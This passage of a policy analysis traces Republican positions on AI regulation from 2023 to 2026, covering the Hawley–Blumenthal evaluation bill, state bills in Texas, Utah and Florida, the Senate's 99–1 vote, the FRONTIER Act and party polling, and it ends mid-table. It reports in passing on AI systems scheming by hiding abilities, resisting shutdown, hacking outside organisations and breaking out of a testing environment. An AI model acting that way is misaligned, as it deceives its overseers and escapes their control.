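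Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who shared the stage that day, both wanted tougher restrictions but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Congress could meet Bannon's first demand by tightening controls on chip exports, without limiting any American company.

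### The religious objection

Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican consultant who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced much of the unease on the right to the belief that God made humans in his image and that they are "not to be superseded by anything else". Joe Allen reports for Bannon's *War Room* podcast on transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He told Woolf that he considered building AI "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon", because its makers wanted to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God".

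Allen's book, *Dark Aeon*, describes transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", in a passage that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes. Allen says the merger has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones. He told Salon (2025) that Bannon was not being literal when he called Elon Musk and other technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit.

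Allen's objection would still apply if a government evaluator tested a superhuman model and found it obedient and harmless. His argument therefore supports banning such systems better than it supports testing or licensing them. He and secular researchers who fear extinction can agree on a ban, though for different reasons.

Other Christian leaders wanted much less. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowed. One signatory, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and worries that AI is replacing their thinking. He tells students to let it write "an outline but not a manuscript", advice about using AI well that doesn't depend on fearing a godlike AI.

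Peyton Hornberger, who works with Steinhauser, sorted the movement's worries into "two big buckets", one for acute harms and one for existential and long-term risks. Paxton's argument belongs with the acute harms, while Allen's and Bannon's are closer to the long-term risks. According to Blaze Media, Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time" and the most important event in human history. Greene's case for state powers fits neither bucket because it would apply to any technology. Hawley worried about both kinds of harm.

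### What they said before Trump returned to office

Much of this dissent predated Trump's second term. Hawley proposed licences for powerful models in 2023. On 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the election, he was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that heard former OpenAI insiders criticise the company's approach to safety. When the podcast Hearts of Oak (2024) interviewed Allen in February 2024, he was already transhumanism editor of *War Room*, and *Dark Aeon* was on sale with a foreword by Bannon.

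In April 2023 Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, interviewed Musk, who said that AI could destroy civilisation. The warning reached a large conservative audience, but the interview is weak evidence of what Carlson himself wanted the government to do. Woolf later counted him among the populists in Trump's movement who were at odds with its technology investors. Some Republican legislators also acted during the campaign. In March 2024 Utah passed a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some dealings with customers.

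The fight over state powers came later. Greene voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium and said afterwards that she had not known it was there. Huckabee Sanders and the other governors were responding to the same proposal.

Hawley, Bannon, Greene and Carlson all supported Trump in 2024, although his platform promised to repeal Biden's order, the first national rule on dangerous models. They could support him without giving up their worries about AI because he had attacked the order as censorship, which they also opposed. Their dissent therefore survived the campaign, but it does not seem to have hurt Trump until his allies in Congress tried to take powers away from the states.

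### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

On 29 September 2025, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which covered both present harms and loss of control over AI. Hawley's office presented it as a response to the unchecked risks of technology from "Big Tech companies" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The bill's text focuses much more on AI escaping human control than that description suggests.

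The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include:

- a loss of control, for example when a system pursues goals its designers did not intend or resists being shut down
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators by hiding its abilities or aims
- the use of AI as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
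- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

The bill uses the Biden AI order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but its requirements are stricter. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the department asked for them. Nobody could release a covered model, including by publishing its weights, without taking part in the programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

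However, to comply, a developer would only have to take part and supply what the department requested. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a company could lawfully release one that the department had found dangerous. Firmer limits would depend on Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", an unusual proposal from a Republican senator.

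Like the 2023 framework, the bill combined different harms, which could appeal to many voters but is less suited to laboratory testing. Testers can try to make a model deceive them, but its effect on the labour market depends on how many employers use it and for what. The definition of loss of control is also very wide. It includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended", which, read literally, could cover a recipe chatbot that gives legal advice.

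The Senate sent the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. In late 2025, AIP's tracker for the bill listed one Democratic co-sponsor, Blumenthal, and no Republican co-sponsors. Nearly a year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

### Republican bills in Texas, Utah and Florida

Texas acted before the White House began pressuring state legislators. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans AI systems intended for certain uses, including encouraging self-harm or crime. It puts no special duties on developers of frontier models. Because the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year, State Senator Angela Paxton feared that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would leave her state unable to respond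 until 2027.

The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google executive, addressed AI risk more directly. His 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). It would also have protected employees who raised concerns, much as California's SB 53 does. PYMNTS reported that a committee had approved the bill unanimously and that it capped penalties at $1 million, the minimum daily penalty under Hawley's bill.

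On 12 February the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo that called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further explanation (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Fiefia told NPR that the memo was why his bill never came to a vote (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

Other Republicans protested. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing colleagues in Utah and elsewhere to abandon such bills. HB 286 failed despite these protests, but Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reported that Utah bills on fake explicit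 images and on chatbots that simulate relationships were still advancing.

Florida shows that the Trump administration did not always tolerate state laws on present harms, though Utah alone might suggest that it fought only those on frontier models. Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed an "AI Bill of Rights" on 22 December 2025, eleven days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The bill would have banned companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship, from talking to children without a parent's consent. Companies would have had 45 days to correct violations and could then have faced fines of $50,000. Although it was a child-safety bill, the administration contacted the speaker of the Florida House to discourage it, according to Caputo (2026), in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*.

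Governor Ron DeSantis, who wanted the bill, warned of "an age of darkness and deceit". Leek found "an inherent evilness" in machines that maintain a relationship the user believes is real, so even a bill about children could draw on moral language close to Allen's. The state Senate approved the bill 35–2 on 4 March, and it died in the House nine days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

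DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. House speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, again refused to take up the bill and said he expected Congress to deal with AI "soon" (WGCU, 2026). DeSantis had already answered that argument in March, saying that "big tech won't let Congress do anything" (WPTV). Perez had opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, so the bill might well have failed without any pressure from Washington. Even so, Trump's position gave Perez a reason acceptable to Republicans for blocking a bill that almost every state senator had supported.

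### Hawley's push in autumn 2026

In September 2026, after reports that AI models had hacked outside organisations, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their 2025 bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, had joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in a House bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned his own kill-switch bill, though senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

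Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of Congress acting on AI safety before the midterms was essentially gone. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax".

On 30 September Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and had attacked outside computers. He compared them to any other product, arguing that if a company recklessly makes one that shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the company should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He had just announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal penalties for hacking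 apply to both. By the next day he had introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

A liability law would let Hawley address fear of runaway AI without asking senators to accept any prediction about superintelligence. But a victim would have to show recklessness, which usually means that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. He also warned that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind. Neither recklessness-based nor strict liability directly prevents a catastrophe, and no company could pay for a large enough one.

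Most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed close to Trump. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more receptive and asked about transparency, incident reporting, fraud and harm to children. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports that John Thune, in the Senate leadership, accepted that "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary, while Johnson preferred a voluntary framework. In October, Hawley returned to the subject of children and joined Blumenthal in questioning Google about its marketing in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026).

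Allen thought politicians like these could change conservative opinion because people look to them "for social proof, for signaling". In his view, Trump was telling supporters that the technology billionaires were "the good guys", while Blumenthal, Greene and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, were sending the opposite signal. But Blumenthal is a Democrat, so a signal from him might make Hawley's bills look less conservative.

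Few of the best-known dissenters have a vote in Congress. Bannon, Allen and Carlson hold no office, Greene left the House in January 2026, and DeSantis's final term as governor ends in January 2027. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship that month, when Democrats take over the Senate, and his 2025 bill will lapse with the old Congress. The bill may have a better chance of passing in the new Congress if he reintroduces it, because Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee and Blumenthal's party will decide which bills reach the floor. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Hawley would have to persuade Republicans who have so far preferred Trump's voluntary approach.

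## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

Nearly every Republican senator voted with Hawley on AI once, on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and the president's technology advisers wanted the ban, so the majority should have kept it if AI regulation had clearly become a party issue. The vote is therefore evidence that the 2024 campaign had not made it one, but weaker evidence than the margin suggests, because many Republicans joined the winning side only once the ban was certain to fail.

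### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The moratorium began in the House of Representatives, where the Commerce Committee approved it in May 2025 during a 26-hour session, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The ban came with no federal rules to replace the state laws. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill, which also covered taxes, health care and immigration, by 215 votes to 214. Members did not vote separately on AI, and opposition grew only afterwards, as Woolf notes, so the House result is weak evidence of how many Republicans wanted the ban.

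The ban faced a procedural problem in the Senate. Under a process called reconciliation, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd rule lets senators remove anything that has no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on either, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal grants. States that wanted broadband money would have to hold off on AI rules. Adam Thierer, who favoured overriding state AI laws, said this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule", according to R Street's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. He thought reconciliation was the realistic route, if not the best one, and wanted Congress to write a federal framework afterwards.

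The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the provision in June but then asked Cruz to redraft it so that it would not affect the main $42 billion broadband programme. Cruz's provision added $500 million for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said his new wording of 25 June still put the whole $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Linking the ban to grants helped it comply with the Senate's rules but lost it support. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected for a reason unrelated to AI, that it endangered popular internet grants.

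Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and listed David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, among its backers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also endorsed it. Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" of rules in a statement that Cruz's staff published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

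The opponents were more numerous, and many were Republicans. Besides Sarah Huckabee Sanders and the 16 other Republican governors, they included 40 state attorneys general and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to Cantwell's statement. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress. Republican senators from the 17 governors' states could not support the ban without opposing a governor of their own party.

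### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the Republican whose choice mattered most. The moratorium could have stopped her state from enforcing laws on AI-generated deepfakes and on AI in education, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Tennessee also had the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and others from AI imitations.

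Blackburn first tried to negotiate a weaker ban with Cruz. Axios (2025) reported that in late June she privately sent him a version that lasted two years instead of ten and exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, child-safety laws and rules on lawsuits for harm. A few days later they agreed on five years. Inside Privacy reported that the deal exempted certain state laws, and the Daily Caller News Foundation described the five-year pause as a condition for states that wanted a share of the $500 million.

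The deal lasted about a day. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. She argued that Lutnick could still use the broadband money to force states to accept it. On the right, Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

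On 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a framework for online privacy. Bannon's campaign may have hastened her decision, but her objection came first, since her private proposal had already protected Tennessee's laws. Her statement still allowed for a federal law to replace state rules, provided that Congress protected children and privacy first.

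Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced an amendment that day to delete the moratorium. Cantwell then offered the same amendment with Blackburn, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as another sponsor.

### How many Republicans really opposed the ban

Senators voted shortly after 4 a.m., during a long series of votes on amendments to the budget bill. They had already held at least 45 votes, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one to have passed by then, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Mark Beall, by then a lobbyist for AI safety, told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there" for the moratorium.

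Cruz also realised that the ban would fail. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but she asked for a roll call. Cruz then voted to delete his own provision. Other supporters had the same incentive, because voting to keep the ban would achieve nothing and could appear in an opponent's advertisements for years. In June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news site, described the proposal as so widely condemned that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have had no choice but to reject it.

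Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". His vote is consistent with the suspicion that more Republicans would have defended the ban if they did not have to face voters again, though he is only one case.

Public positions before the roll call give a better estimate of real opposition. Three Republicans had rebelled, by Woolf's account: Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment. If those five had joined all 47 Democrats and independents, and every other Republican had defended the moratorium, the result would have been

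47 + 5 = 52 votes to remove it, against 48 to keep it.

Five senators are about 9% of the Republicans, compared with the 98% who voted for the amendment. The true number who opposed the ban was probably higher, since some senators may have told their leaders privately that they would not support it. Axios also mentioned an unspecified number of Republicans who valued their own states' AI rules. But Paul and Johnson also opposed the budget bill because of its cost, so AI may not have been their main reason for resisting.

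Republican leaders also could not lose more than three of their senators if they wanted to keep the moratorium. The amendment to remove it needed 51 votes, because a tie would have defeated it, so four Republican defectors were enough. Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill itself 51–50, with JD Vance breaking the tie (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, 2025). Three Republicans voted against the bill, the most it could lose and still pass.

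The tech right does not seem to have fought very hard either. Leicht suggests that it held back because the ban was likely to lose once it drew wide attention. He argues that leaving early also helped it avoid blame from the ban's opponents afterwards. This is compatible with Sacks's support for the ban, since an adviser can endorse a proposal without using his influence to save it.

The vote shows that AI regulation did not divide the parties strictly in mid-2025. Several Republicans publicly opposed the White House, and many Republican state officials supported them. But the vote does not show that Senate Republicans agreed with Democrats about AI, because roughly nine in ten Republican senators had not publicly objected to a ten-year ban.

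### What the opponents were protecting

The argument for state authority had the widest support among Republicans outside Congress. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators all stood to lose power under the ban, so their support for the argument is weak evidence of how worried they were about AI.

Child safety probably mattered more to Blackburn, who made it a condition of her support and cited it again when she left the deal. It also gave other Republicans a reason voters would easily understand. Musicians had a narrower but unusually direct interest, because Blackburn's first proposal named the ELVIS Act among the laws to spare. Publishers had less at stake, because their main complaint was that AI companies trained models on copyrighted work. Copyright is mostly federal law, which a moratorium on state laws would not have affected.

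Fear of advanced AI is the only one of these explanations that directly concerns AI risk, but it is hard to find in the main sponsors' statements. Cantwell's examples of useful state laws covered robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn talked about children and privacy. Bannon and Hawley did worry about more powerful systems. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled that Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to say Congress had to "burn this proposal to the ground". But Hawley also worried about present harms, so even his vote cannot be attributed entirely to fear of catastrophe.

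No state law on catastrophic risk was in force when the senators voted, so the vote is not strong evidence of what Republican senators believed about AI risk. It still mattered a great deal for AI safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law later that year, and under the original moratorium neither state could have enforced its law until 2035 without risking federal money.

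### The defence bill and the December order

Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. "Preempt" is the legal term for overriding state law with federal law.

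House leaders considered attaching the new language to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Opponents of preemption would then have had to choose between accepting it and voting against money for the armed forces. As with the budget bill, supporters would have avoided a separate vote on AI. Objections from both parties kept the language out of the final defence bill of December 2025.

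Trump acted without Congress on 11 December by signing Executive Order 14365. He told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and set up a task force under the attorney general to challenge state laws in court, according to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal law, and Congress had passed hardly any AI laws. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage state legislators, as could the direct pressure the White House applied in Utah and Florida in early 2026.

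On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended in its National Policy Framework that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026), which the order could not do itself. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* pointed out that the document was a non-binding list of recommendations and contained no instructions to federal agencies.

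Two days earlier Blackburn, who had done more than any other Republican to defeat the moratorium, had published a draft law to create "one federal rulebook for AI". She called it the Trump America AI Act and said it would put the president's December order into law, according to Biometric Update. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, AI developers' liability and repealing Section 230. The draft was largely consistent with her position in July 2025. She had refused then to block state laws until Congress passed protections of its own, and the draft paired such protections with a block on state laws. The 99 votes therefore settled little, because a senator could vote to remove the moratorium and still want federal law to override state laws.

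### Safety rules in exchange for limits on states

The 2025 moratorium would have taken powers from the states and given them nothing in return. In 2026, the most serious proposals offered national rules for frontier models in exchange. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the first in June, a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

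Obernolte and Trahan took the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, one of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was talking about loss of control, which almost nobody had mentioned as a reason for the vote a year earlier.

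Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the bill would work. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The duties grow with the size of the company:

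| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also give a federally licensed outside evaluator continuing access to its records |

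The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.

In exchange, states could not impose new requirements on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as the main targets. States would keep their child safety laws, their general laws, and their power to regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

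The FRONTIER Act would nearly reverse who loses from preemption. The 2025 moratorium threatened state laws on deepfakes, children and musicians' voices, so groups with little in common united against it. The FRONTIER Act would leave those laws in place but override the ones written to prevent catastrophe. Most of the 2025 coalition would have no direct reason to fight it, and AI safety advocates would have to decide whether the federal duties were worth more than the state ones.

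Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but endorsed the bill after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill would override state laws at once, while the market for outside evaluators would take years to develop, and that the preemption had no end date, whereas the June draft had limited it to three years. The first objection is hard to dismiss. The bill gives officials 180 days just to write the rules for licensing evaluators, so for a while companies would be free of state audits without yet facing the federal checks meant to replace them.

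The group also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. That is true in most cases, but the commerce secretary's emergency power is an important exception. Its value would depend on how readily a secretary used it, and an administration that preferred voluntary testing might never use it.

### Stalled talks and the new majority

Senators were working on a similar exchange. By early September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while the federal law would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block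 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had offered the states no federal safety rules.

The talks soon stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both accepted that no committee would act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", meaning the weeks between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

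By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor a national safety law to replace state rules. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Trump's order against state laws remains, but California, New York and Illinois keep their laws on frontier models unless a court blocks them.

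Senate Democrats have begun to debate how to use their majority to put AI guardrails in place quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the next majority leader should have a "day-one plan" for AI, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). He proposed outside evaluation of models, a special Senate committee on AI, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. He did not say whether federal rules should override state rules.

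Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to pass the Senate. At least four Republicans would therefore have to support any AI safety bill, and Cruz and others have made clear they want limits on state rules in return. Democrats may find those limits harder to accept than they did in the summer, when they were in the minority and had less bargaining power.

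## What polls show about Republican and Democratic voters

Republican senators would risk less by voting for an AI safety bill if their own voters wanted one. Most Republican voters probably want stronger rules, but the size of that majority and the gap with Democrats depend heavily on the question asked. Since 2023, the gap between the parties has followed a different pattern for general concern about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, support for regulation, and trust in the government to regulate.

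### Concern about AI in daily life

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were the more worried party at first. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that by June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. In 2023 the figures were 59% and 46%. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.) The Republican lead in concern therefore changed by

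(50 − 51) − (59 − 46) = −14 points.

Republicans became less worried, which accounts for 9 of these points, and Democrats became more worried, which accounts for the other 5.

Chance differences between samples are too small to explain this. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August of that year, and the June 2025 survey covered 5,023. For a survey of about the smaller size, Pew Research Center (2026) gives margins of error of 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats. The margin on the gap between them is

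√(2.3² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.2 points,

and the margin on a change in that gap between two such surveys is about 4.5. A change of 14 points is well outside it, while the 1-point gap of June 2025 could easily be zero.

After 2023, Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats became more worried, as one would expect if voters were following their leaders. Because Republicans had started out more worried, the two parties' levels of concern converged. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) described this as a new consensus, but it may be temporary if the parties keep moving in opposite directions. The Democratic rise may also have little to do with the campaign, since the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had already climbed from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. The Republican fall is harder to explain without politics.

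Other pollsters' figures from 2026 suggest that Democrats have since become more negative about AI than Republicans. In April, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). At most 47% of Republicans can have had an unfavourable view, so the gap was at least 14 points. The difference was smaller on a milder question. In a June and July survey of 1,320 people, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That 5-point gap is within the margin of error for party groups in a sample of that size.

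### Belief that AI could threaten humanity

In an August 2023 YouGov survey of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the Miami radio station WIOD. The parties were closer on extinction than on everyday concern that summer. Two years later, the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported that 56% of Americans worried AI would threaten humanity's future and that apprehension was fairly similar across the parties. But its example of that similarity was a question about whether AI would make people less lonely, not about extinction.

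Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after reports that AI models had hacked outside organisations. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind other countries, to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to give high priority to keeping the lead. A person can accept that AI might destroy humanity and still think that stopping would be worse if China continued, so disagreement about slowing down is not evidence of disagreement about the danger.

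The same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could reasonably be concerned about it without thinking it likely.

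National totals cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats still nearly agree about AI risk, as they did in 2023. The most direct test would be to repeat YouGov's 2023 question word for word and compare the parties again. Until someone does, the evidence that AI risk has become partisan among voters is much weaker than the evidence that AI policy has.

### Support for regulation

Before the 2024 election, Republican voters worried more about AI than Democratic voters did but were less keen on regulating it. Governing (2023) reported Pew figures from that August in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought government rules on AI would go too far. The Blaze's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* described a similar pattern in a poll of over 1,000 voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Republicans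 were more sceptical about AI's effects on society but generally wanted less regulation, while 66% of Democrats expected to benefit personally from advances in AI. Republican distrust of both technology companies and the federal government would be consistent with these results.

The AI Policy Institute polled nearly 1,000 people online in the week of the Republican convention in July 2024, just after the party had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Robertson (2024) reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* that 48% of both Trump's and Biden's voters thought a second Trump administration should put protecting Americans from AI harms above staying ahead of China. Among Trump's voters, 31% favored the strictest possible approach to regulation and 3% favored removing all regulations, compared with 30% and 5% of Biden's.

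Republicans and Democrats differed much more over the repeal itself. Republicans were 20 points more likely to favour it, but only 43% of them did. At least in this poll, the party's official position therefore lacked majority support among its own voters when the party adopted it.

A poll of this size allows only a rough comparison between parties, though. The institute's June 2026 survey had 1,007 likely voters, including 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats (AI Policy Institute, *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). With groups that small, the margin of error on the gap between them is more than 7 points. If the 2024 groups were similar in size, there could have been a modest difference in either direction despite the identical 48% figures.

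Pew's larger survey of 12 to 18 August 2024 did find a difference between the parties. In that survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

By 2026 the gap seemed to have more than doubled. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI:

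| | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
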